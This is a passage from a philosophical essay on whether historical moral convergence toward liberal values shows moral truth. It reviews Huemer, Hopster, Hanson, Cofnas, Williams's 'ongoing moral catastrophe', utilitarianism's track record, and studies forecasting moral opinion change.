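The philosopher Jeroen Hopster adds some obvious counterexamples. The last century brought two world wars and several genocides, slavery survives where it is illegal, and some countries became less liberal during the 2010s. In *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2019), he says the trend looks neater than it is, partly because people choose their examples from a Western point of view. But he accepts that many societies have generally moved in the direction Huemer describes, across many issues, and that this needs an explanation.

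### Why moral truth might explain it

Huemer does not think the trend could be due to chance, because the changes all fit one outlook, have gone in the same direction for centuries, and have reached nearly every country.

He first considers whether evolution could explain them. If liberal values had always helped people to have more descendants, they should have spread long before recorded history. If they never did, natural selection explains the old illiberal values but not the new liberal ones. And if they have only recently become useful, they have spread too fast for genetic change to be responsible. For example, when the United States abolished its segregation laws in the 1960s, racists had not started having fewer children than everyone else.

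Culture changes faster than genes, and most of us believe that slavery is wrong because somebody taught us so, but that doesn't explain why the teaching changed. The need to win a civil war partly explains why Lincoln freed slaves, but not why countries without a civil war abolished slavery too. Perhaps industry made slavery unprofitable everywhere, but Huemer says something else must then have made women's suffrage popular, war less glorious and torture less acceptable at around the same time, which he finds too much of a coincidence.

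He thinks we should expect this trend if liberalism is roughly true and people have some ability to see it. In other subjects where there are facts to discover, societies disagree at first and later converge. In an ancient Egyptian story, the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, while the Iroquois said a muskrat had piled mud on a turtle's back. Astronomers in Egypt, Japan and Venezuela now all say the Earth formed from a cloud of gas and dust about 4.5 billion years ago.

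On this account, moral progress can come in small steps. Culture and emotion strongly influence almost everybody, so even an unusually clear-sighted person will move only a short way from the views of his time. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that rulers should tolerate other religions, but he excluded atheists because he thought nobody could trust their oaths. Once people had accepted Locke's position, later reformers could go further. Huemer expects reformers to win more often than they lose, because they are less biased than their opponents and argue better. He also expects them to have more influence, since reflective people are more likely to become writers, professors or leaders.

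The claim about influence is doubtful for most of history, because the most influential people were often those who owned slaves and ran empires. Huemer himself remarks that aristocrats, who were secure and well off, spent their time oppressing everyone else.

Huemer thinks injustice can explain a change in the law, even though he accepts that moral facts, like mathematical ones, don't cause anything. He thinks one can explain an event by showing that it was to be expected. On his account, people were likely to abolish slavery sooner or later because moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, slavery is seriously unjust, and people tend to abolish what they regard as seriously unjust.

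People might also have abolished slavery without learning anything new about its morality. The forum post *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* suggests that ignorance is too comforting an explanation for past atrocities, because people may regularly do what they know is wrong. Thomas Jefferson, for example, owned slaves while supporting their eventual emancipation. If many slaveholders were like him, people's moral understanding of slavery changed less than their willingness to give up its benefits.

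### Explanations that leave moral truth out

Hopster argues that the coincidence is much smaller than Huemer thinks, because the changes influenced one another. Slavery was usually a racist practice, so campaigns against one affected the other, and American women and black Americans both appealed to rights. Countries also copied each other. The American Revolution encouraged the French one, and Indian independence inspired other colonies. The members of the United Nations negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, after many of them had seen in the war where Nazi racism led. So we can't count each country that adopted liberal values as independent evidence.

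Societies have also grown richer, healthier and better educated, and they trade with strangers of many kinds, so they face similar problems and may solve them with similar norms. Hopster relies here on work by the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who argues that the abolitionist campaign could succeed only once wage labour offered a competitive alternative to slavery. People had disputed the morality of slavery long before that. If seeing the moral truth were enough to end slavery, it is hard to say why the earlier arguments failed. *The dynamics of moral progress* takes a similar view of abolition. It treats changes in belief and institutions as intertwined, but identifies social and economic conditions, and the conditions under which people form their beliefs, as the main causes.

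Huemer might reply that someone still had to notice that there is no relevant difference between, for example, a member of one's own tribe and a foreigner. Hopster thinks the wish to be consistent can account for this. Someone who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat feels pressed to find a difference between them or change her mind about one. This is a plausible account of how people argue, but it is incomplete because consistency doesn't determine which differences are relevant. A slaveholder could be consistent by treating all slaves equally badly. Hopster concedes that the demand for consistency can also lead people to exclude more of their fellow humans, and uses historical experience and social conditions to explain why it has mostly led them to include more.

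The economist Robin Hanson, in *Testing Moral Progress*, thinks wealth explains most of the trend. Researchers who compare values across countries find that two main factors account for much of the variation, and one is closely related to average income. Richer countries score higher on this factor, countries' scores rise as they grow richer, and an unusual jump in wealth brings an unusual jump in score. Yet within a country, the people who hold the values linked to this factor are not richer than the rest. This weakens Huemer's point about aristocrats, because the effect may depend on how rich a society is rather than on how rich a person is. A pattern can hold among individuals but not among societies, as with saving, where rich people save more than poor people but rich societies do not save more than poor ones.

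Hanson also objects that rational people should not be able to predict which way they will change their minds. If a society is 30% confident that slavery is wrong and expects to be 60% confident in a century, it already has reason to be more confident now. Its changes of mind should therefore look like a random walk, whereas Huemer describes a steady trend. But the changes need only be unpredictable to the society itself. If slavery is wrong and evidence keeps arriving, someone who already knows that it is wrong would expect the society's confidence to rise. The objection also assumes that the society is rational, but Huemer says that early societies were badly biased, and a bias that wears off slowly would produce a steady trend.

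Cofnas attributes moral change mostly to self-interest. Ordinary people don't want to be bullied, robbed or conscripted for somebody else's benefit, so they tend to demand better treatment when they gain power. Their success encourages others. In 1780 a slave named Bett heard a public reading of the Massachusetts constitution, which said that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. The French revolutionaries declared the rights of man in 1789, and two years later Olympe de Gouges answered with a declaration of the rights of woman. Cofnas asks why the revolutionaries in each case didn't see that their arguments applied to slaves and women, and suggests that they wanted rights for themselves and were not discovering a truth about everybody.

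Cofnas adds that people who live in peace become more sensitive to violence and more empathetic. Europeans once watched executioners burn people alive, later found even public hangings intolerable, and in many countries eventually abolished executions. Cofnas thinks empathy evolved because it helped our ancestors' relatives and allies, so he doesn't regard it as a way of detecting moral facts. His account needs empathy because self-interest alone can't explain why people have become more concerned about animals, which can't revolt.

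All of these causes are compatible with moral truth. Wealth might make people more liberal by giving them the schooling and security to think clearly, just as it pays for telescopes. But the trend is weak evidence for liberalism if the same causes would have made people liberal even if liberalism were false. Suppose someone thinks liberalism is 50% likely to be true, and that if it is true, there was a 60% chance of a trend like the one we see. If she agrees with Huemer that the trend would otherwise be a great coincidence, she may put its chance at only 10% if liberalism is false. The likelihood ratio is then 6, and her confidence rises to about 86%. If Hopster and Cofnas persuade her that the trend was 50% likely even if liberalism is false, the ratio is 1.2 and her confidence rises only to about 55%.

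Cofnas concludes that convergence by itself supports neither side, but Hopster thinks history favours those who reject independent moral truths, partly because they can explain decline and disagreement as easily as convergence. However, an explanation that would have fitted almost any course of events gains little support from fitting the actual one. Hopster's more specific claims, such as that abolition had to wait for an alternative to slave labour, gain more support because historians could have found them to be false.

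### What if moral facts are ordinary facts?

Huemer's opponents mostly attack one kind of moral fact, the kind that causes nothing and that we know by rational intuition. Leffler (2024), in *Contingency, sociality, and moral progress*, presents a dilemma. Our moral attitudes owe a great deal to upbringing, fashion, group loyalty and other influences that could have led us almost anywhere. If these influences have no connection with the moral facts, it would be extraordinary luck if they had led us to the truth. If there is a connection, it needs explaining, and Leffler thinks any explanation involving facts of this kind will be poor, because it wouldn't let us predict when or where people will discover a moral truth. By contrast, if trade makes countries more peaceful by improving their attitudes to each other, we should see more peace where trade has grown.

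Leffler assumes that there has been moral progress and argues that other accounts of morality explain it better. Arruda argues that constructivists, who tie moral truth to a process of reasoning, have to explain how moral progress is possible, just as realists do.

Some realists think that moral facts are natural facts, which can have effects. The philosopher Andres Luco holds that moral thinking evolved because it helped people cooperate, and that to think morally is to judge what impartially promotes the well-being of everyone who interacts. On a view like this, the wrongness of slavery lies largely in the misery it causes. That misery can make slaves run away or rebel and make other people pity them, so the wrongness of slavery helps end it.

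This removes the mystery from Huemer's explanation but also makes it less useful as evidence. Everyone can agree that the misery of slaves helped to end slavery. Someone who denies that wrongness consists in misery will expect the same history, so the history isn't evidence for or against Luco's account of wrongness.

Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, makes a similar argument from self-interest. He grants that Cofnas has undermined the argument for moral facts of Huemer's kind. But on an older view, dating back at least to Thomas Hobbes, moral facts are facts about what it is rational for people to do in pursuit of their own ends. If that is right, people who demand better treatment for themselves are following the moral facts after all. The oppressed gain from liberal rules, and so do their oppressors in the long run, because oppressed people tend to revolt.

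Arvan thinks this kind of theory can be tested, because its defenders propose different mechanisms. The philosopher David Gauthier, for example, starts with how people who compete for scarce goods harm each other, such as by polluting. He argues that rational people would want a joint agreement to deal with these harms, and that others will freely accept only an agreement that treats everyone fairly. Historians could look for signs that societies became liberal through this kind of bargaining.

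Even if they found them, it would show that self-interest leads people to liberal rules, which is not the same as showing that morality consists of self-interest. Arvan admits that some tyrants and slaveholders did well out of oppression all their lives, and that this raises a question about whether moral norms apply to everyone. A theory that couldn't say that a successful slaveholder acted wrongly would conflict with one of the firmest judgements anybody has. (It would also have little to say for animals.)

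The philosopher Hanno Sauer questions whether moral views have converged at all. In *Moral Teleology* (2023) he says there is strong evidence that people in all cultures and periods have shared their basic moral values, so they did not start out disagreeing about them. If he is right, much of the trend must be changes in the norms derived from those values as circumstances changed. Sauer still believes in progress. He thinks that larger groups, new technology, social movements and experiments in ways of living push societies towards improvement, and that institutions then preserve the gains. He sees no need for moral facts that are independent of what people think.

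### Judging the past by the present

Leffler and Sauer both assume, as most of us do, that things have got better. But we judge this by our present values, and any path to those values would have looked like progress to the people at the end of it.

Suppose a society has a yes-or-no view on each of ten moral questions. Each century, it has a one-in-ten chance of reversing its view on any given question, for no good reason. Its present members count how many of their views their ancestors held.

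| Centuries ago | Answers that match today's, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 9.0 |
| 0 | 10 |

They see a thousand years of improvement that speeds up as it approaches their own time. People five centuries from now will see the same curve and rate today's society 6.6 out of 10.

Huemer emphasises that moral changes have fit together under one outlook and happened in most countries at once. The model leaves out both features, since random reversals would have neither. But a trend can have both and still be a decline. A devout villager in 1300 might think that people should obey God, the Church, their parents and their lord. Suppose she learned that over the next seven centuries people began to work on the Sabbath, lend at interest, tolerate heretics, divorce, and answer back to their parents. These changes also fit together, went on for centuries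 and spread across much of the world, but she would see them as a decline because people had steadily become more disobedient.

In later essays on what he calls cultural drift, Hanson describes another way a whole civilisation might go wrong together. He argues that humanity used to have many small cultures, and that famine, disease and war weeded out those whose customs served them badly. Today a few enormous cultures share most of their values, change them quickly, and are rich and safe enough to survive a harmful custom for a long time. He fears that such cultures can drift towards values that will eventually ruin them, and his main example is falling birth rates. Hanson judges values by whether they help a culture to last. A morally wrong custom can do that as well as a right one, so he hasn't shown that drifting values are getting morally worse. But if he is right about how values now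 change, worldwide agreement on a recent value is much weaker evidence than agreement among many cultures that had each tested it.

Huemer's best answer to the charge of circularity is that liberalism goes against our biases. Natural selection and competition between societies would lead us to expect people to favour their own group and admire successful conquest. The belief that all people are moral equals conflicts with these tendencies, so he thinks it looks like the product of reflection. He also gives the example of adultery. A man whose wife bore another man's child might spend years raising that child instead of his own, which would explain why men came to feel so strongly about adultery. Traditional religious law made it punishable by death, whereas today it is grounds for divorce.

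This argument has the advantage of not depending on whether we like the result. But going against a natural inclination is not a reliable sign of truth. The villager could point out that fasting, chastity and obedience also go against natural inclinations. And most people have never been at the top of a hierarchy, so the belief that nobody is above them suits their interests.

The comparison with science doesn't help Huemer much here either. People who reject an astronomical theory can still see that it predicted an eclipse correctly. To avoid circularity in ethics, we would need a similar test that people on both sides of a moral change could accept.

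### Solving problems

The philosopher Philip Kitcher offers one such test. He holds that moral rules began as a remedy for people's failure to respond to each other's needs, which made it hard for them to live and work together. A new rule is progress if it solves such problems better than the old one. We can judge this without knowing the ideal morality, just as we can tell that one boat leaks less than another without knowing what a perfect boat would be like.

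Some changes pass very clearly. A Yanomamö warrior in the Amazon told an anthropologist that his people were tired of killing but could not trust their enemies to stop. After a colonial government suppressed fighting in New Guinea, an Auyana man said that life was better because he could leave his house in the morning without fear of being shot. These men were judging peace by standards they already held while they were at war. (That doesn't mean they approved of everything else that colonial rule brought.)

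The test is less helpful when people disagree about what the problem is. For an American planter in 1850, the problem was that slaves kept escaping, and a law that forced northern states to return them was a solution, while for the slaves the problem was the planter himself. Kitcher can say that the planter failed to respond to other people's needs, and that moral rules exist to correct such failures. But the planter could reply that the earliest moral rules governed relations within a small group, and that he treats the members of his own group well. Saying that the slaves' needs should count as much as his assumes the moral equality that the test was supposed to support. Appealing to morality's original function doesn't justify that assumption, because what morality first did for people doesn't determine what they should use it for now.

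### Including more people

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell focus on the growing number of people whose interests others take seriously. As Cofnas describes their theory, people can develop either an exclusive or an inclusive morality, depending on their surroundings. It was safer to shut strangers out when they were likely to bring disease, violence or competition for food, but people benefited from being open to strangers who brought opportunities for trade or marriage. People in prosperous and secure societies see fewer signs of danger, so they become more inclusive.

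This explains why progress can reverse, since a war or an epidemic may bring the old reactions back. But it doesn't explain everything. Cofnas objects that men excluded women because men had more power and didn't have to care what women wanted, not because they thought women were a dangerous foreign group.

Inclusiveness is also not a neutral standard of improvement, because people disagree about whether the moral circle should include foreigners, animals or fetuses. Someone who believes that a fetus has the same moral status as a child will see the spread of legal abortion as a narrowing of the circle, while someone who doesn't may see it as more freedom for women. Sauer treats the expanding circle as one of many kinds of progress, and often a by-product of others.

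One version of the argument avoids this circularity, but it covers fewer cases. People often excluded or harmed others because of false beliefs. Those who burned witches thought that witches caused storms and killed livestock. Anyone who learned that this was untrue could see that burning them was a mistake, without giving up any moral principle. The same goes for people who denied women an education because they believed that women couldn't benefit from it. But not every old practice depended on a factual mistake. Alexander the Great's soldiers did not need any false belief about the Persians to think that conquering them was glorious.

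### Reasoning better

One could instead ask whether people have become better at reaching moral conclusions. If they know more, contradict themselves less and have less to gain from the answer, we have some reason to trust their conclusions before we know what they concluded.

This supports the liberal trend only if better reasoning helped to cause it. Rehren and Blunden (2024) find no good evidence so far that moral reasoning causes moral progress. Such evidence is hard to get, partly because reasoning may work directly, by changing people's beliefs, or only indirectly. A pamphlet against slavery might persuade slaveholders, or it might persuade none of them but help opponents of slavery to organise. In the second case, better arguments would have contributed to abolition without improving the slaveholders' reasoning.

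Hopster suggests that historians can look at who took part in the argument. As women, former slaves and their descendants gained a public voice, opinion about their treatment changed greatly. He takes this to support his view that moral change comes from dialogue and not from experts who perceive moral facts. But a realist can use the same evidence. A former slave knows things about slavery that the owner doesn't, so a debate that includes her is better informed. Her interest in the outcome may bias her, but the owner had an interest too, and nothing counterbalanced his before she could speak.

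A standard of this kind still has moral content if it requires that everyone have an equal say, because that is close to Huemer's principle that people are moral equals. The villager of 1300 would see no reason to let heretics vote on heresy. She could more easily accept that a judge should hear both sides, get the facts right and not profit from the verdict, because her own courts at least claimed to respect these rules.

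*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) considers whether a better method might be progress in itself and not just a means to it, using Kitcher's later theory of "democratic contractualism" as its test case. If so, we would not need to judge the verdicts the method produces. But a society could then make moral progress by adopting an excellent procedure and, through bad luck, using it to bring back torture. It seems better to treat a good procedure as evidence that a change was an improvement.

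That evidence is stronger for some changes than for others, even within the liberal trend. The case against slavery came to include the testimony of people who had been slaves, and it persuaded many who had no stake in it. People may have become more tolerant of some luxury or private habit simply because they could afford it. A theory that conflicts with our view of slavery therefore has much more to explain than one that conflicts with our view of the luxury, although both views are recent and people in rich countries now take both for granted.

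## What does the record of moral error say about practice and about theory?

People accepted slavery for thousands of years, and many of those who profited from it seem to have had a clear conscience. Evan Williams argues that we are probably making a comparably serious mistake without noticing (*The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, 2015). He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility. His benchmark is about a million victims a year.

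Williams's first argument is an induction from history. He doubts that any society before ours avoided all three of oppression by race, sex or religion, unnecessary wars, and the routine torture of prisoners or witnesses. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they crucified people and owned slaves. Some generation may get everything right, but he expects that its parents will have got nearly everything right. His own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, which suggests that his generation is not the one.

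His second argument is that a society can go wrong in many ways. Suppose we consider 15 practices and are 95% confident, for each one, that it is not catastrophic. If the practices are independent of each other, the chance that none is catastrophic is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. Often no option is clearly safe. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States permits about a million killings a year. If consciousness is what matters, and a pig has even a hundredth as much of it as a person, then killing a hundred million pigs a year is a catastrophe. If neither fetuses nor pigs matter, our culture may be pressing about a million women a year to disrupt their lives by raising children from accidental pregnancies, out of a mistaken sense of duty.

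The 46% depends heavily on the assumption that the doubts are independent. The chance of a catastrophe would be only 5% if all 15 doubts had a single source, so that either every practice is wrong or none is, and 75% if at most one of the practices could be wrong. Real doubts are a mixture. We can't be punishing criminals both too harshly and too leniently, but someone who is wrong about eating pigs is probably wrong about eating cows. Williams thinks his figures are conservative anyway, because a full list would be much longer than 15 and some of the probabilities would be higher than 5%.

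Even if he is right that we are probably wrong about something, that gives little support to any theory that condemns a particular practice, such as eating meat. Suppose we learned that at least one of the 15 independent practices is catastrophic. The chance that a given one is catastrophic would rise only from 5% to about 9% (0.05 / 0.54 ≈ 0.093).

The argument gives us more reason to doubt a theory that never conflicts with current practice. Such a theory approves of all 15 practices, so it can be true only if all 15 are acceptable. On Williams's figures, we should be at most 46% confident that they are.

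### Is the present less prone to error?

One could object that Williams judges past societies by present values, which may be wrong. But this is not much comfort. If our values are right, our ancestors made terrible mistakes, and the induction can begin. If our values are wrong, we are mistaken now. (We might be mistaken harmlessly, for instance by condemning duels that were in fact acceptable, so the second possibility need not amount to a catastrophe.)

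A better objection is that history gives us fewer independent cases than it appears to. Laplace's rule of succession estimates how likely something is to happen again when it has happened every time so far. After *n* independent cases, and with no other information, it gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If ten independent societies all went badly wrong, the next one would have a 92% chance of doing so too. But societies copied each other's customs and shared causes of error. If the ten amount to three independent cases, the probability is 80%, and if they amount to one, it is 67%.

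There are also reasons to think our society differs from the past societies the rule generalizes from. Women and the descendants of slaves can now vote, publish and sue. We also know how past societies deceived themselves, and can look for the same excuses in our own thinking. Williams replies that the Romans lived through a relatively stable period, whereas our technology and society are changing ever faster, so it would be even more naive for us than for them to suppose that we have reached the right moral views.

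Both points seem right, and together they suggest where errors remain. Giving people a voice corrects the wrongs they can complain about. Several of Williams's candidates involve victims who can't complain, such as animals, fetuses and future generations, or who have no vote where the decisions are made, such as the foreign poor.

His benchmark is also easier for a large modern state to meet. In a country of 300 million people, a mistake that harms one person in 300 each year is enough, while a Greek city of 30,000 could not have reached a million victims even by enslaving everyone in it. A modern state might therefore judge most moral questions better than any earlier society and still be more likely to do wrong on this scale.

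Since we don't know which practice is the catastrophic one, Williams wants us to prepare for finding out. He would put far more resources into science and moral philosophy, and he would keep laws easy to change. In 1861 Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government any power to abolish slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. The states never ratified it. Williams thinks that even people who favoured slavery should have opposed it, because they might have been wrong. He would accept sacrifices on the scale of a war to speed up moral discovery, though he admits that a later generation might have to undo some extreme measures too.

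Southern slaveholders said that abolition would damage their economy and disrupt their way of life. Williams says they were right about that, and wrong only in thinking that these losses could outweigh the importance of ending slavery. So people's complaint that a theory demands great sacrifices of them may be accurate and still be poor evidence that the theory is false.

### Was only the scope of morality wrong?

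Some philosophers think the basic norms people live by were sound all along. According to common morality theory, everyone who takes morality seriously shares a core of norms, such as those against killing people, causing them pain and breaking promises. Slavery looks like a counterexample, because so many people accepted it. Lindsay (2005), in *Slaves, Embryos, and Nonhuman Animals*, examines a defence that separates the content of these norms from the range of individuals they protect. On this view, a slaveholder knew as well as we do that one must not beat innocent people or sell their children, but he mistakenly did not apply these norms to slaves.

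Lindsay thinks this reconciles the theory with the history of slavery but also limits its use, because a common morality that leaves open whom its norms protect can't settle disputes about embryos or animals. He still finds common morality useful where everyone agrees about whom its norms protect.

Mill gives a reason to doubt that scope was the whole problem. He says the Stoics taught that people had moral obligations to their slaves, and that everyone knew of this belief once Christianity was dominant. By his account, the Church tried for more than a thousand years to make people act on it and had hardly any success, even though it could make kings give up their wives and send hundreds of thousands of people on crusade. This account is generous to the Church, which owned slaves itself. If Mill is right, many masters kept slaves even though they admitted that the slaves counted morally.

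A defender of common morality could say that these masters had the right moral opinions but failed to act on them. That is probably true of some of them. But a master can believe that he owes his slaves food and mild treatment without believing that he ought to free them. He includes them in morality but has a false belief about what one person may do to another, which is an error of content.

Torture is also hard to explain as an error of scope. Courts that tortured witnesses knew that the witnesses were human beings and members of their society. If witnesses are said to have fallen outside the scope of the norm against causing pain, then any error could be an error of scope, and the claim that the norm's content was sound would mean very little.

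Even so, the distinction can help us weigh a conflict. Everyone agrees that the surgeon's visitor counts morally, so a utilitarian who says that the surgeon may kill him contradicts a norm that people have long applied to people like him. A theorist who says that pigs count for much more than we suppose disagrees with ordinary opinion about who counts. Even defenders of ordinary opinion admit that it has a bad record on that question, so conflict with it there is weaker evidence against the theory.

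### Do theories have a better record?

Perhaps people who reason from a theory make fewer of these mistakes. Karnofsky, in *Future-proof ethics*, says common sense has a "horrible track record" in ethics, and looks for an approach whose verdicts will still look good after much more moral progress. His best candidate derives ethical decisions from a few principles. It weighs benefits and harms to different individuals on a consistent scale, and counts every being that can feel pleasure or suffer. He says this kind of ethics arguably has a history of being ahead of its time, though he has reservations about it.

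The usual example is Jeremy Bentham, who in the 1770s and 1780s called for homosexuality to be decriminalised. England was then executing about two men a year for it, according to the Bentham scholar Philip Schofield. Bentham argued that the law should not punish harmless activities. He also opposed slavery and the death penalty and wanted legal protection for animals. *John Stuart Mill*, a profile on a utilitarianism website, says Mill was the second member of Parliament to call for women's suffrage.

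Bentham's case is better evidence than most. When a reformer's books have helped to form our views, our agreement with him is partly a result of his influence. The companion profile, *Jeremy Bentham*, says that his editor kept his manuscripts on homosexuality from the public after his death, so they can have done little to bring about the change in opinion that later vindicated them.

Mill and Bentham also made moral errors. *Doubts about track record arguments for utilitarianism* points out that Mill worked for the East India Company for 35 years and defended a "vigorous despotism" over colonised peoples. Bentham worked hard on the Panopticon, a prison designed to keep inmates under constant surveillance. Kant, whom utilitarians like to use for contrast, wrote racist things and denied that we have duties to animals. But in 1795 he condemned slavery and European colonialism, so his record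 on colonial rule is better than Mill's.

The theory did not settle the matter for other utilitarians either. Bentham opposed the spread of colonial empire, according to Reason's *The Happiness Philosophers*, a review of a book about the early utilitarians. Stephen, also a utilitarian of a kind, attacked Mill's case for the equality of women. If the principle of utility can lead intelligent people to both sides of a question, then something else, such as better information or more sympathy, must partly explain why some of them chose the right side.

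People with no such theory also reached these conclusions, sometimes earlier. In 1688 four men in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote to their Quaker meeting that slavery broke the rule of treating others as we would like them to treat us. The Quakers took no action then, and many went on owning slaves, but in 1776 their yearly meeting in Philadelphia barred members from doing so, 13 years before Bentham published his main work on utilitarianism. Massachusetts had a law against cruelty to animals in 1641, and Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* 77 years before Mill's book appeared.

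*Doubts about track record arguments* uses such examples to suggest that British utilitarians may have been lucky in their surroundings, since some of these ideas were already current in the English-speaking world and spread later in Germany. It is also hard to tell whether Bentham's theory produced his opinions. He said he first noticed the treatment of women when he was eleven. Mill wrote that he had believed in equality between the sexes for as long as he had held any political opinions, but his father was a utilitarian, so he may have acquired the theory and the opinion together.

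Theories have also helped people to do great harm. From 1907, many American states passed laws that allowed doctors to sterilise people whom officials judged unfit to have children. Doctors sterilised about 60,000 people under these laws. When the Supreme Court upheld one of them in 1927, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that it was better for the whole world to prevent such births. A utilitarian can fairly defend the principle by replying that the supporters of eugenics were wrong about heredity and ignored the suffering they caused, so a proper calculation would have condemned the laws. But people who set aside a customary restraint because of a calculation have less to stop them from doing harm when the calculation is wrong.

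In a worse case, several million people starved when the Soviet government forced peasants into collective farms. Marxism is more a theory of history than an ethical theory, but it gave officials a similar confidence that they could override what people were used to. *A rant on FTX, William MacAskill, and Utilitarianism* (2022) complains that philosophers who want to reshape the world neglect this kind of risk. It responds to the collapse of a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had embraced utilitarian ideas, but still calls utilitarianism a beautiful theory and a useful tool, if people use it prudently.

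### How to find a prophet

None of these lists proves much, because whoever draws one up can choose what goes on it. Suppose 50 theorists each reject the custom of their time on 20 questions, with an even chance of being right on each one. On average, about one of them will be right 15 or more times by luck alone. If later generations read only that theorist, his theory will look like an excellent guide. This could well have happened with the utilitarians, since we may remember Bentham and Mill better than Stephen partly because their side won.

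A critic can just as easily select cases where utilitarians were wrong. Eugenics and Stalin are weak examples, though, because religious people and socialists supported eugenics, as did people who appealed to the general welfare, and Stalin was not a utilitarian. To test utilitarianism fairly, a historian would need a list of every position that utilitarians took at a given time, compiled without looking at how things turned out, and a similar list for non-utilitarians of the same country, class and education. *Doubts about track record arguments* concludes that the existing record is very weak evidence about whether utilitarianism is sound, and this seems right.

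The record is more useful as a reply to the criticism that utilitarianism fails by its own standard because people who believe it will talk themselves into doing harm. Bentham and Mill did a good deal to reduce suffering, so believing the theory does not always lead to harm. But a theory can be good for people to believe without being true, and false theories have strongly motivated fanatics of every sort.

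### Conflicts ahead of the trend and against it

Anyone who counts Bentham's view of homosexuality as a success for utilitarianism is trusting today's moral opinion over the opinion of 1785. This is slightly awkward for utilitarians who also say that present opinion is no guide to the truth. They can avoid the difficulty by trusting the direction in which opinion moves rather than current opinion itself.

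If moral opinion tends to move towards the truth but has not yet reached it, a true theory should conflict with current practice, mostly in the direction opinion is moving. A conflict of that kind supports the theory.

| How the theory compares with present opinion | Chance if the theory is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the theory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
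| Conflicts, ahead of the trend | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.5 | about 0.52 |
| Conflicts, against the trend | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1/6 | about 0.07 |
| Does not conflict | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.9 | about 0.28 |

A theory that gives animals more protection than current law does might belong in the first row, and one that puts wives back under their husbands' authority belongs in the second. Both conflict with present opinion, but she becomes more confident in the theory about animals and nearly gives up the one about wives.

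If she believes that moral change has nothing to do with truth, a false theory is as likely as a true one to be ahead of the trend, and as likely to be against it. The ratio is then 1 in both cases, and her confidence stays at 0.30. She may well be unsure which view is right. Suppose she thinks the two views are equally likely, and that if change does not track truth, any given theory has a 30% chance of being ahead of the trend and a 20% chance of being against it. Conflict with practice then raises her confidence to about 0.41 if the theory is ahead of the trend, and lowers it to about 0.18 if the theory is against it. Most of the disagreement about these cases is therefore about whether moral change has been progress.

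A theory can be ahead of a moral trend without being where the trend ought to end. Europeans have punished criminals less and less cruelly for centuries, but it does not follow that we should stop punishing them altogether. A trend therefore gives less support to a theory far ahead of current opinion than to one slightly ahead. People can also disagree about what the trend is, as Huemer and the devout villager of 1300 would. Opinion and behaviour may also diverge, as when people become more opposed to cruelty to animals while eating more meat from factory farms.

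### Forecasting moral opinion

The calculation requires knowing which way opinion is moving. Researchers in Sweden have tried to predict this from the kinds of argument people can give for each side. They say that most people respond to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, while mainly conservatives respond to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. A side with more arguments of the first kind has what they call an argument advantage. Liberals who change their minds will mostly move towards that side. Conservatives are open to both kinds of argument, but they follow because they hear more and more people defending the favoured side.

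Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, tested this by publishing forecasts before the data came out. They measured the argument advantage by asking people which of a list of general arguments, such as that someone acts unfairly, could support each side. They then forecast American opinion on 102 issues, and the next round of the General Social Survey covered 60 of them.

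The forecasts were right about the direction of change for 68% of the 60 issues, compared with about 50% for guessing and 60% for continuing past trends. They were much worse at predicting the size of the changes, explaining 13% of the variation. Their typical error was about 5.4 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for a forecast of no change. The survey had switched from interviews to an online questionnaire during the pandemic, and its response rate had fallen from 60% to 17%, which probably made the forecasts less accurate. When the researchers left out 14 issues connected with the killing of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol, the forecasts were right about direction 76% of the time and explained 39% of the variation. But the researchers chose to exclude these issues after seeing the data, so the first set of figures is more trustworthy.

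The theory also fits changes outside the United States. In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) compared the argument advantage on 33 issues with how opinion had moved in 94 societies since the 1980s. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect fit and 0 no linear relation. In analyses planned in advance, they found correlations of 0.87 for ten issues in one set of surveys and 0.54 for fifteen in another. The correlation across all the data was 0.63. An earlier study from the same group, *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, reports 0.79 for 35 policies.

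These correlations are weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. The researchers measured the arguments after most of the changes had happened, and people may find it easier to think of good arguments for the side that has been winning. But Greeks and Americans gave almost the same answers, as did younger and older people, which is some evidence against this bias because these groups presumably hold different opinions.

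The researchers' theory clearly failed in one case. Arguments about fairness and liberty favour giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, but support for this has fallen. The researchers suggest that people were reacting to the growing number of immigrants, which the theory leaves out. Trends can also stall. Downey (2023), in *Backlash of Homophobia?*, discusses a Gallup poll in which the share of Americans who find same-sex relations morally acceptable fell from 71% to 64% in a year. He doubts that this was a lasting reversal, but the General Social Survey also recorded a fall, from 62% in 2021 to about 55% in 2024. It is too early to say whether the long trend has ended.

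Even perfect forecasts of what people will believe in 2050 would not show whether those beliefs are right. The method records what kind of argument each side can use but not whether the argument is sound, so a weak appeal to fairness counts as much as a good one. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* reports a study in which people often used arguments about harm in debates about women's bodies because such arguments persuade, rather than because harm was their real concern.

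More importantly, opinion would drift in the same direction even if the neglected arguments were good. If loyalty and authority do matter morally, liberals are failing to respond to some relevant considerations, and that failure shifts everyone else's opinion. The devout villager could accept the whole theory as an explanation of how the world went wrong. The global surveys also show growing acceptance of keeping found money, which few philosophers would count as a moral discovery.

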